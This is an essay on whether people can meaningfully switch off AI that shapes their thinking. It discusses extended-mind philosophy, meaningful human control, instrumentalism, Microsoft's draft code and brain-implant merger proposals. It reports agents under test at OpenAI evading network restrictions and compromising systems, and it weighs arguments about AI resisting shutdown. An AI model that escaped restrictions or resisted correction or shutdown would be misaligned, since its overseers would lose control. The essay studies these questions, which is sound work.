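# Human control and the off switch when AI is part of a person's thinking

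## The off-switch argument and the ways AI enters a person's thinking

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that people can direct a system, correct it and, as a last resort, turn it off. The off switch is prominent in public debate because it seems to settle the question of control, however clever the machine becomes. According to the off-switch argument, people built the machine, so they may use it or stop it as they see fit. This argument works well enough for a factory robot, but less well when the machine helps to form the judgement of the person who holds the switch. A chat assistant may do this for someone who consults it all day, and a brain implant may do it more directly.

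Suppose a woman has used a chat assistant for a year to draft letters, plan her week and get advice before she answers a difficult colleague. One evening she wonders whether she relies on it too much and, out of habit, asks the assistant. It gives a sensible reply, listing signs of over-reliance and suggesting that she keep using it but spend an hour a day without it. She finds this reasonable and keeps her subscription. Nobody stopped her from cancelling, but the assistant supplied the considerations she used to decide whether to keep it, and its maker earns money when she stays. She might have reached the same view without asking it, but she cannot easily tell, because a year of such conversations may also have shaped what seems reasonable to her.

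Written out in full, the off-switch argument needs five premises:

1. People made the machine.
2. Whoever makes or owns a machine may decide how to use it and when to stop.
3. The machine has a switch that works.
4. The person holding the switch can judge when to use it.
5. Switching the machine off wrongs nobody and costs little.

Hardly anyone disputes that people made the machine. The premise about ownership is more complicated, because the maker, owner and user of an AI system are often different parties. The woman in the example owns neither the model nor the computers that run it. She can stop using the product, but the company can withdraw or alter it for everyone, including her.

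People who use the argument also tend to treat three claims as one: that they are entitled to switch the machine off, that they are able to, and that they would decide wisely when to do it. They are entitled to if they made or bought the machine and switching it off wrongs nobody. They are able to if the switch works and they can reach it in time. Deciding wisely depends on good judgement and on what would be lost by stopping the machine. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A hospital visitor is able to unplug a ventilator but has no right to, while the owner of a runaway car has the right to stop it but may not manage it in time. The woman with the assistant has both the right and the means to switch it off, but it is unclear whether she would decide well, and arguments about ownership can't improve her decision.

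### Butler, Turing and Wiener

Doubts about the argument are older than computers. In *Erewhon* (1872), the English novelist Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed most of their machinery after a learned treatise, the "Book of the Machines", persuaded them that machines would one day rule them. The idea grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler had published under a false name in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The "Book of the Machines" focuses less on the danger of any single engine than on what machines have already done to their users. It argues that machines have made people think and feel as they do, and that people would die out within weeks if every tool vanished at once. An opponent replies that machines are only limbs that people keep outside their bodies. *Erewhon* is a satire, and it is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, but neither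 side of the fictional dispute treats the user as separate from the machine.

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined machines that think better than people do, and allowed that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The remark leaves open how anyone would recognise such a moment. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, Turing thought, the species would feel greatly humbled. In another talk that year he expected machines to take control eventually, and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) later turned Turing's idea into a formal model, in which the machine has reason to preserve the switch only to the extent that the human's choice carries information about what is good for her.

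Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), attacked the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a common attitude of "the man in the street" that, since nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, a man-made machine must stay open to human interference at any time. He wanted his readers to reject this attitude entirely. His evidence, modest by later standards, was that game-playing programs of the day adjusted their own strategy by reviewing records of past games. At checkers, they could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

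Much of Wiener's worry concerns time. A machine may act on its data faster than its operators can follow, so that they do not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He compares paralysis, in which the patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because he does not sense the position of his limbs. An operator with a perfect switch and no information is like the patient with ataxia. The problem can also develop slowly. The owner of a bottle factory that runs at maximum output may go bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

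A chat assistant works at the pace of conversation, so speed is rarely the problem for the person using it. Ataxia is a closer comparison, because the woman in the example can reach the button but can't judge her own position except through the assistant.

Wiener drew another objection from slavery. Cruelty aside, he thought slavery contradicted itself, because slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. This is a guess about history, and the contradiction is not strict, because an intelligent being might sincerely want to obey. The example still shows how someone can lose control while keeping every formal right. The Roman could have sold the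 philosopher at any time, but he did not want to, perhaps largely because of the philosopher's influence.

### When a tool counts as part of a mind

Wiener pictured person and machine as "two agencies essentially foreign to each other", coupled in pursuit of a common purpose. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers used the same word, coupling, for a relation in which the two are no longer foreign to each other. They argued that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind if they play the role of a mental process. In their sense, a coupled system is a person and an external thing that act on each other and together carry out a piece of thinking. If the external thing is removed, the person's competence drops, much as it would if they lost part of their brain.

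"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, discusses the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. It cites research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that a player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees in imagination, but only about 300 to select the rotate button and have the screen do it. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit at all, so rotating it on the screen does the same job as rotating it in the head. The paper uses this example to support the parity principle, which holds that if a part of the world works as a process we would without hesitation call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

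The better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. They then imagine a twin of Otto who has an identical brain but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there instead. The twin's belief differs from Otto's because their notebooks differ. Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered with,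 but they give no general answer.

The usual reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum once he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, points out that one could describe Inga in the same roundabout way, as someone who believes that her memory holds the address and then consults it. Nobody does, because she simply uses her memory, just as Otto uses his notebook.

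Clark lists three conditions, which philosophers now call the trust-and-glue conditions, for a resource to count as part of a person's mind. First, the resource is reliably available and the person typically turns to it. Second, the person accepts what it delivers more or less automatically, with about as much trust as in a clear memory. Third, the information is easy to get at when the person needs it. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, as does an imagined implant that rotates images on command. A book in one's home library does not, and Clark also rules out mobile access to Google, because users do not endorse what they find there without scrutiny. Otto had also consciously endorsed each notebook entry at some earlier time and wrote it down for that reason, but the original paper expresses doubt that belief requires this.

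A chat assistant on a phone is available and easy to reach. Unlike Otto's notebook, it produces many sentences that the user has never seen or approved. Whether it passes the test of automatic acceptance depends on the user. A user who checks the answers keeps the assistant outside her mind, by Clark's test, and keeps the detachment she needs to judge it. A user who has stopped checking meets the condition, but the same habit leaves her badly placed to decide whether the assistant should be part of her mind, which is a difficulty for the off-switch argument. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, sees a related gap, that a person might apply the conditions only once, and proposes "maintainability" as a fourth condition.

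The philosopher Keith Butler raises an objection to the extended mind that bears on the off switch. He argues that the brain makes the final decision about how to act, and that a notebook, which decides nothing, is therefore outside the mind. If he is right, a person stands apart from the device and can judge it. Clark replies by applying the same test to the brain. If only the frontal lobes made final decisions, the test would exclude the rest of the brain from the mind. Stored memories decide nothing by themselves either, and a mind without them would be only a bundle of control processes. This reply works well against Butler's boundary but is less effective on the practical question, because a person without a single inner decision-maker can still be better or worse at stepping back from one source of advice.

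Kim Sterelny's objection is more troubling for anyone who would treat a commercial assistant as part of a person's mind. Notebooks and databases sit in a shared space where other agents can sabotage them or plant falsehoods, whereas the parts of a body have evolved together under pressure to pass each other reliable signals. People therefore vet what reaches them from outside. Clark accepts the point about manipulation but denies that people are so cautious about everything they perceive. Where they are less cautious, he thinks, the argument for an extended system could still hold. He may be right about the boundaries of the mind, but the worst case for human control is a resource that the user no longer vets and other people can still alter.

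The woman's difficulty remains whichever side of this dispute is right. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, compare the thesis with its main rival, embedded cognition, which holds that outside resources influence a mind that stays inside the head. Influence alone is enough to cast doubt on the premise that the holder of the switch can judge when to use it. The choice between the two views matters more for who is to blame for a decision and whether switching off wrongs anyone. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruitment consultant, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is a tool that influenced her, attention turns to its developer. If it is part of her cognitive apparatus, the biased decisions are hers, as they would be if the bias were in her neurons. On the extended view, Clark and Chalmers suggest,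 interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. In those cases, the premise that switching off wrongs nobody would need its own defence.

### A scale of integration

AI systems differ widely in how closely they join with their users. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* describes a continuum that runs from handing a whole task to a machine, through extension, to learning the machine's method and no longer needing the machine. The scale below takes the paper's idea of close coupling and carries it further, to devices implanted in the body.

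| Kind of system | Example | What the user loses when it stops | Premise under most strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional tool | A program that translates one letter | A convenience | None, unless it acts too fast to stop |
| Constant assistant | A chat assistant consulted all day | Advice and a habit | The holder can judge when to use the switch |
| AI extender | A translation system that a translator works through, sentence by sentence | An ability | Stopping costs little |
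| Reading implant | A device that turns brain signals into speech or cursor movements | A way to speak or act | Stopping wrongs nobody |
| Stimulating implant | A device that sends current into the brain to treat an illness | A treatment, perhaps a settled mood | The holder can judge, and stopping wrongs nobody |

The off-switch argument is strongest when a person uses AI as an occasional tool. Someone who uses a program to translate a text, for example, can compare the translation with others or throw it away, and her own way of working has not changed.

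The constant assistant affects the work at an earlier stage. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper on advanced students, describes how an AI-generated response may lead a student to reframe a problem, ask a new question or reconsider an earlier assumption. A good teacher does the same, and people don't generally think pupils lose their judgement by having teachers. But deciding whether to keep using the assistant also starts from a framing and some assumptions. If those come from the assistant, the user is judging it partly by ideas it supplied.

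An AI extender is an AI system that does cognitive work as part of its user's thinking instead of acting on its own. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, whose coupling with a person enables or improves cognition, such that the person loses all of the benefit, or more than all of it, when the element is absent. A user loses more than all of the benefit if a skill has decayed from disuse and left her worse off than before she started. They distinguish A[E], a person A extended by a system E, from A + E, a person and a system that collaborate, and A ← E, a person whom the system has replaced. Translation can take any of these forms. In the extended form, the translator delegates some sentences, translates others herself and corrects output that makes no sense, and the pair translates better than either could alone.

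By this definition, switching off an extender always causes its user some loss. The loss may be small, and the person can often recover from it by practicing or getting another system. But the premise that stopping does little harm depends on the case, and it grows weaker the longer the person uses the extender. The extenders that Hernández-Orallo and Vold foresee also learn from their users and adapt to them, which makes a replacement worse than the original. They warn that companies seeking profit and users seeking ease may let extension outpace any real gain in ability, until users lose control of the partnership. They recommend, among other things, that designers make it possible to decouple an extender without disabling its user.

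They do not count interventions in the brain as extenders, because in their view an extender has to lie outside the head. Clark and Chalmers would see no great difference, since they do not treat the skull as the boundary of the mind. But putting the device inside the head does matter for the off switch. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. Suppose a paralysed man can speak only through an implant that reads his brain activity. Software might be able to turn it off in a second, but that would take away his speech, and with it his means of objecting. If clinicians or a company hold the controls, the person entitled to turn the implant off is no longer the one able to do it. People do not normally think that the manufacturer of a device someone needs in order to speak may withdraw it at will.

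A stimulating implant acts directly on the brain. In closed-loop stimulation, the device adjusts its output to the brain activity it measures without waiting for the person to decide, which raises Wiener's problem of machines that act before their operators can intervene. If the current affects mood or motivation, it is already influencing the patient as she weighs whether to turn it down. With the current off, her illness may influence her instead, so neither state is obviously a neutral one from which to judge. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* explains that, under the extended mind thesis, physical processes outside the brain can realise desires as well as beliefs and memories. Someone who changes the device's settings may then be changing what the patient wants.

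The scale ranks uses of AI by how closely the AI is integrated with the person, not by how much it threatens their judgement. An implant that moves a cursor may leave its user's opinions unchanged, while a free chat program that anyone can delete from their phone may influence most of what its user decides in a day.

### Control that needs more than a button

Philosophers and engineers who found an off switch inadequate have developed a stricter standard called meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared a responsibility gap, meaning a death for which no person could properly be held responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) adopts two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who consider both necessary. Both conditions apply to the whole system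 of people and machines.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. Similarly, a person who changes jobs whenever the new salary is higher, and never otherwise, tracks money. A system meets this condition for meaningful control if its behaviour changes when the relevant reasons change.

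The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. The system's behaviour must also be traceable to that understanding. A supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules fails this condition, even with a foot on the brake. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the responsibility people place on someone should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, it would be unfair to blame the woman with the assistant for effects she could neither see nor prevent, merely because she had a cancel button.

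Some critics find the concept ill-defined, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask how anyone is to identify the relevant human and the relevant reasons. Coupling makes those questions harder to answer. A close match between the assistant's responses and the woman's reasons is weaker evidence of good tracking if earlier conversations helped produce those reasons. Tracing is difficult for a different reason. It requires at least one person to understand both the model's training and the woman's situation, but the engineers know nothing about her quarrel with her colleague, and she knows nothing about how they trained the model.

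## The view that people may switch off whatever they have built

Some people who build AI or study its ethics think that none of these difficulties affects people's basic right to switch off what they have built. They regard any machine, however clever, as an instrument. In their view, nobody needs its consent to stop it, and whoever runs it is responsible for what it does. This position, often called instrumentalism, is more careful than the popular attitude Wiener attacked, because its best defenders discuss makers' duties as much as their rights.

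### Bryson on owning robots

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson states the position bluntly in the title of her 2010 paper, *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she means owned servants, and she explicitly does not mean owned people. She claims that having servants is good and useful as long as it dehumanises no one, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that it is right and natural for people to own robots, and that it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons. Her definition of a robot includes a digital assistant that listens and talks.

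Bryson thinks there is no real question that people own robots. People design, manufacture and operate them, and set their goals, sometimes only indirectly by specifying how the robots will learn. She mainly concludes from this that people remain responsible for what robots do. The operator of a tool ordinarily answers for the damage it does, or the manufacturer does if the tool was badly made, and calling a robot a moral agent would let both escape that responsibility. She compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

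Her more everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. The machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could, but when the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody can apologise or find the passenger a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved on wages, but people can now hold it only to a lower standard of service.

Pope Leo XIV expressed a similar concern in October 2026, when he argued that legal personhood for AI would obscure human responsibility. Company law gives his argument some support, because a company is a legal person and limited liability protects its shareholders from many of its debts. But shareholders can also wind a company up, so legal personhood does not by itself rule out an off switch. The Pope's argument is a good reason to keep a human answerable for what a machine does, but it does not settle whether the machine has interests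 of its own.

Bryson also worries about wasted attention. In the mid-1990s she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet many well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. She argues that people have limited time for relationships, and that giving time to a machine often leaves them less for one another. She allows for exceptions, since isolated elderly people are healthier with companions such as dogs, and a robot might help some people in a similar way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that it is safer to be generous in granting the rights of agency, because trivialising a sentient being would be such a bad mistake. Bryson sympathises with this argument but thinks it overlooks what people lose by being so generous.

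Her most distinctive proposal is that builders should be responsible for ensuring that owners owe a robot no more than the ordinary decency they would show any artefact. She thinks builders should back up the robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. They should avoid giving it a human shape where they can, let owners see the program behind the friendly interface, and make sure that the robot does not suffer. On this account, an owner may switch a robot off with a clear conscience only because its builders have made that possible.

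### Subordinate AI at Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, applies similar thinking to systems far more capable than those of 2010. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he asks for "a subordinate, controllable AI". He bases his argument less on ownership than on danger. If a system can keep improving itself beyond human ability, people will have to contain it indefinitely, and he has met nobody who can explain reassuringly how to do that. He would therefore build systems for particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, with real limits on their autonomy. In a December 2025 interview, covered in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Executive Vows To Halt AI Work If It Imperils Humanity*, he promised that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us".

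This argument is better than the one from ownership because it can persuade someone who doubts that making a thing gives you rights over it. It also partly answers Wiener's objection that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, because Suleyman is willing to give up some of the intelligence, or at least some of its breadth.

Suleyman also worries about what people will believe. In *seemingly conscious ai is coming*, he argues that how people perceive their AI systems is what matters in the near term, and he mentions reports of users who think their AI is God or have fallen in love with it. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’* reports his argument that people may push for legal protections if they come to believe that AI can suffer or has a right not to be shut down. The public could then be unwilling to let anyone use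 a working off switch. The evidence for this forecast is mostly anecdotal, although Bryson's colleagues were reluctant to unplug a robot that did not even work. The forecast is also about the effects of believing that AI can suffer, and if some AI system really could, that belief would be true even if its effects were inconvenient.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that applies this view to its own models. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. They must also never expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it should fail the task. Microsoft says its models are "not conscious" and rejects the idea that they might deserve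 welfare or rights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is "deeply uncertain" about the same question.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the code, and planned to use a revised version from 2027 after six weeks of public consultation. Nobody can tell from the draft how well a model trained on it would obey.

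The code also requires a model to follow the code's own rules first, then the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), then the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override the requirements on human control. Under the human control that Microsoft promises, the person talking to the model therefore ranks below both the code and the operator.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) think a ban on resisting shutdown is the right rule for the machine but does not settle who holds the switch or who decides to use it. They separate technical control, meaning that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Their example is an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents under test got around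 network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until after an audit in July, so for two months OpenAI had the right to stop the agents but its staff did not know they needed to.

### The dispute of November 2026

The code is about machines that might resist people, but two months later the leaders of AI companies were arguing in public about the possibility that people might willingly give up control. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant giving up all agency and control in the future. The Straits Times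 reported both remarks in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Neither of them named Anthropic. On 25 November, Mills (2026) connected such remarks to the company in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for the news site Axios. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, unnamed sources told Axios that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

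Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if the promise were true, he wrote, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He also complained that some rival executives repeat the slogan that AI should be "just a tool" without building their products any differently. According to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Suleyman agreed with him.

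Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei's reply separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work unaided. He opposes the first and accepts much of the second, such as an AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. His remark in February 2026 that people really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI is consistent with that distinction if he had particular tasks in mind. His prediction in late 2024 that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around is harder to reconcile with it, although someone can predict a thing without wanting it. He did not address either remark in his reply.

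Everyone who spoke on the record said that people should stay in charge, but they disagreed about how much work people can delegate before being in charge stops meaning much.

### From making a machine to switching it off

While the executives were arguing about what people would lose, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, ask what people might owe the machine. They consider only what they call human-grade AI, which would reason as people do and have a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Their main argument starts from the premise that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. They add that there could be AIs that differ from human beings in no relevant respect, and conclude that such AIs would deserve similar consideration. They hold that only psychological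 and social properties are directly relevant, so it does not matter whether a being is made of silicon or flesh, or who made it.

Schwitzgebel and Garza then challenge the inference from "we made it" to "we may switch it off". Suppose you build such a robot for $1,000 and pay $10 a month to maintain it. After two years you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot objects, and you reply that it owes you its existence and should be grateful for the time it had. They compare you to a couple who raise a happy child until his ninth birthday and then kill him painlessly because they want a boat. The couple argue that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was 18, and that he had eight good years. Nobody accepts this as an excuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza also reject the defence that the robot is legally your property, which they consider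 about as odious as the same defence of human slavery.

They argue that making a human-grade AI adds to the maker's duties toward it rather than cancelling them. The maker's relationship to the AI is somewhat like a parent's to a child or, where the maker controls its whole environment, a god's to a creature. A maker who can set the AI's normal level of happiness is directly responsible for its misery in a way that a stranger would not be.

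If they are right, having built a machine does much less to justify switching it off than it seems to. Switching off a machine that has no interests does not wrong it, whoever made it, but if the machine has interests like a person's, its maker has more duties towards it. So whether people may switch a machine off depends on what it is like. Who made it still matters because, as Bryson emphasises, somebody has to answer for what it does.

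Bryson could accept most of this. She also thinks that control over a machine's design gives its builder duties, and concludes that nobody should build a machine that has moral claims on people. In a later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she argues that no discovery could settle whether AI deserves moral consideration, because societies construct both their machines and their ethics. They have to choose, and she thinks they are obliged "not to build AI we are obliged to". This is the best instrumentalist reply to Schwitzgebel and Garza, and in practice the two sides are close, since Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise against designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. They still disagree about whether moral status is up to us. Schwitzgebel and Garza would say that if a machine can suffer, a society that decides not to count its suffering has made a mistake.

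The instrumentalist reply is good advice to someone who has not yet built anything, but it is less helpful if somebody ignores it or builds such a being by accident. Bryson thought in 2010 that a robot could not mind being frustrated unless people programmed it to. Engineers now train AI systems more than they program them, and no human directed the individual steps that OpenAI's agents took in 2026. This shows that makers do not choose every property of what they make, though it is not evidence that the agents felt anything. Bryson's assurance to owners depends on makers choosing whether a robot can mind being frustrated.

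The moral-status objection still leaves room for an off switch. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, and ASIMO, a small humanoid robot made by Honda, are no more conscious than a laptop. They worry about a passenger who rescues a pleading ASIMO from the sea while a human stranger drowns. Even for human-grade AI, they condemn killing "without very compelling reason". A serious threat to people would presumably count as such a reason, as it can when the threat comes from a human.

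Switching a machine off also need not kill it. If its memory survives and someone can restart it, as Bryson recommends, a shutdown is more like an anaesthetic than an execution. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that backups and copies would probably change what people owe an AI, though they see no general reason to value its life less. An emergency stop that saves the machine's state is therefore much easier to defend than deleting the machine to pay for a magazine.

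That leaves machines whose status nobody knows. Microsoft calls its models "not conscious" without qualification, yet in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, it acknowledges that the science of AI consciousness is "far from settled". It bars the models from claiming feelings because it believes that imitating consciousness makes them harder to control. Schwitzgebel and Garza might support the rule for a different reason. They want an AI's appearance to match its moral status, so that people feel neither too much for it nor too little. The rule achieves this if Microsoft is right about its models, but if it is wrong, Microsoft would be training a being with feelings never to mention them, and users would keep switching it off without concern.

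### The user and the tool as separate things

Both sides of this debate treat the person and the machine as separate. Bryson says that someone who is tired of a robot can "just turn it off" without asking its opinion. Suleyman wants humanity "in the driving seat". In Schwitzgebel and Garza's story, the robot pleads for its life, but its owner still makes up his own mind. Neither side gives an argument for this separation, probably because it is obvious in the case of a robot or a swarm of hacking agents. It is less obvious in the case of the woman who asked her chat assistant whether she relied on it too much.

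Microsoft has noticed part of the problem. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), models should discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment under Microsoft's draft code, and one of the accompanying tests checks whether a model declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for its user. These precautions are sensible, but an assistant can decline to decide whether someone should leave her job and still supply every consideration she weighs. Suleyman hopes to offer everyone an AI companion that adapts to their life and serves as a sounding board, and such a companion would take part in their decisions.

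Amodei's distinction has a similar gap, because giving advice is neither governing people nor driving a car. In his defence he cited an earlier essay proposing that AI could help citizens by gathering their opinions and guiding them towards consensus, which he takes to imply that humans would still make the decisions. Humans would cast every vote, but the AI would have helped form the opinions behind those votes.

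Bryson comes closest to giving up the separation. She offers readers who dislike the idea of servants another metaphor, Clark and Chalmers' extended mind. If a robot has no goals except those it takes from its user, she writes, there are rational arguments that it is just an extension of that user, and robots might even "extend who we are". She treats the two metaphors as alternatives, but they have different consequences for the off switch. An employer can dismiss a servant and remain the same person, whereas someone who switches off part of her own thinking loses something of herself, and she may have used that part to reach the decision to switch it off. Bryson's condition is also strict. Under Microsoft's draft code, a model would follow the company's rules first, the operator's second and the user's last, so a user who came to treat it as part of her own mind would be relying on something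 that puts other people's instructions ahead of hers.

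## The view that joining with AI keeps people in control

Some technologists would answer that problem by joining each person to an AI so closely that the AI has no purposes except that person's own. In their view, people risk losing control of AI only while it remains a separate agent. They argue that a person would no more need an off switch for a closely enough connected AI than she does for her own memory.

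The argument has three steps. First, a powerful AI is dangerous because it is a separate agent that may pursue its own aims. Second, a close enough connection makes the AI part of a person. Third, whatever is part of a person acts on that person's purposes. If all three are true, the AI's power belongs to the person, and there is no other agent left to control. The first step is plausible, though it leaves out the harm people do with AI on purpose. The second resembles the extended mind thesis. The third is the weakest, and advocates rarely state it.

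### Musk's third layer and Altman's single team

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the best-known case for merging with AI in interviews with the blogger Tim Urban. Urban published them in April 2017 in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* on the blog Wait But Why. Musk describes the brain as two layers, a limbic system that produces urges such as hunger and fear, and a cortex that reasons. An implant would add a digital third layer, linked to a personal AI. Urban explains that just as people say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry", someone whose AI solved a problem would feel that she had solved it herself, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds. Urban thought he understood this one night but struggled to explain it to a friend the next day.

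Musk thinks human control depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between person and machine. He says someone typing with two thumbs sends so little information that a fast AI will "go by itself". He also thinks an AI is more likely to turn on people the more separate it is from them, so he wanted to merge brains with computers before superintelligence got too far ahead.

He also had a political argument. If everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide the future together, and no single person or company could dominate the rest. This argument does not require the AI to be part of anybody, since it would work about as well if billions of people each owned a loyal robot.

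OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a different reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people should want "one team" whose members all care about one another. He allowed for mild forms of merging, such as becoming close friends with a chatbot. But he did not argue that merging leaves people in charge. He thought the merge had already begun, and his evidence was that phones control what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He found it very hard to resist the algorithms himself. These are examples of people losing control by joining with machines, yet the essay recommends joining further. Altman would presumably reply that a successful merge would be different, but he did not explain how.

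### What Neuralink and Merge Labs say in 2026

Musk was still making this argument in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Neuralink's main long-term aim was AI safety, because close symbiosis makes it more likely that AI will serve people, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*. He also said that AI is like a very smart child, whom parents can teach good values but cannot control once it grows up, as Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports. A grown child is a separate agent, which is what the merger is supposed to keep AI from becoming, though someone could hold both views by treating good values as the fallback.

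The technology has also developed more slowly than Musk forecast. He told Urban that people without disabilities would be able to use it in 8 to 10 years. Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, now hopes to implant a chip in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Only about a hundred people worldwide have received implanted interfaces in clinical trials, as Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports, and they use them for tasks such as moving a cursor. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI connected this way would feel like part of its user.

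Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its own stake, presents brain interfaces as a more direct way for people to express their intent. OpenAI also expects AI to interpret that intent from "limited and noisy signals". When a signal is unclear, the software has to guess what the person meant. She may accept a plausible guess even if she had not fully decided what she wanted, and the announcement does not explain how she would notice that she had done so.

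Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory in *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that such a device matters as much as human-level AI, because it would make AI meaningful to people and widen their experience. That hope concerns imagination more than control. The company plans to begin with medical trials and eventually sell to as many people as possible, but it is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026). Its mission statement includes the word "agency", but by October it had not announced any particular application.

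### Cyborgism

The most developed version of the view, which needs no implant, appears in *Cyborgism*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. It proposed a way to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It recommends using base models, which developers have trained only to predict how a text continues and have not yet turned into assistants. A base model calculates how likely each possible next word is, software uses those probabilities to pick one and add it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The essay argues that such a model has no lasting goal. Its text drifts off topic and loses coherence, and it can't tell the current date.

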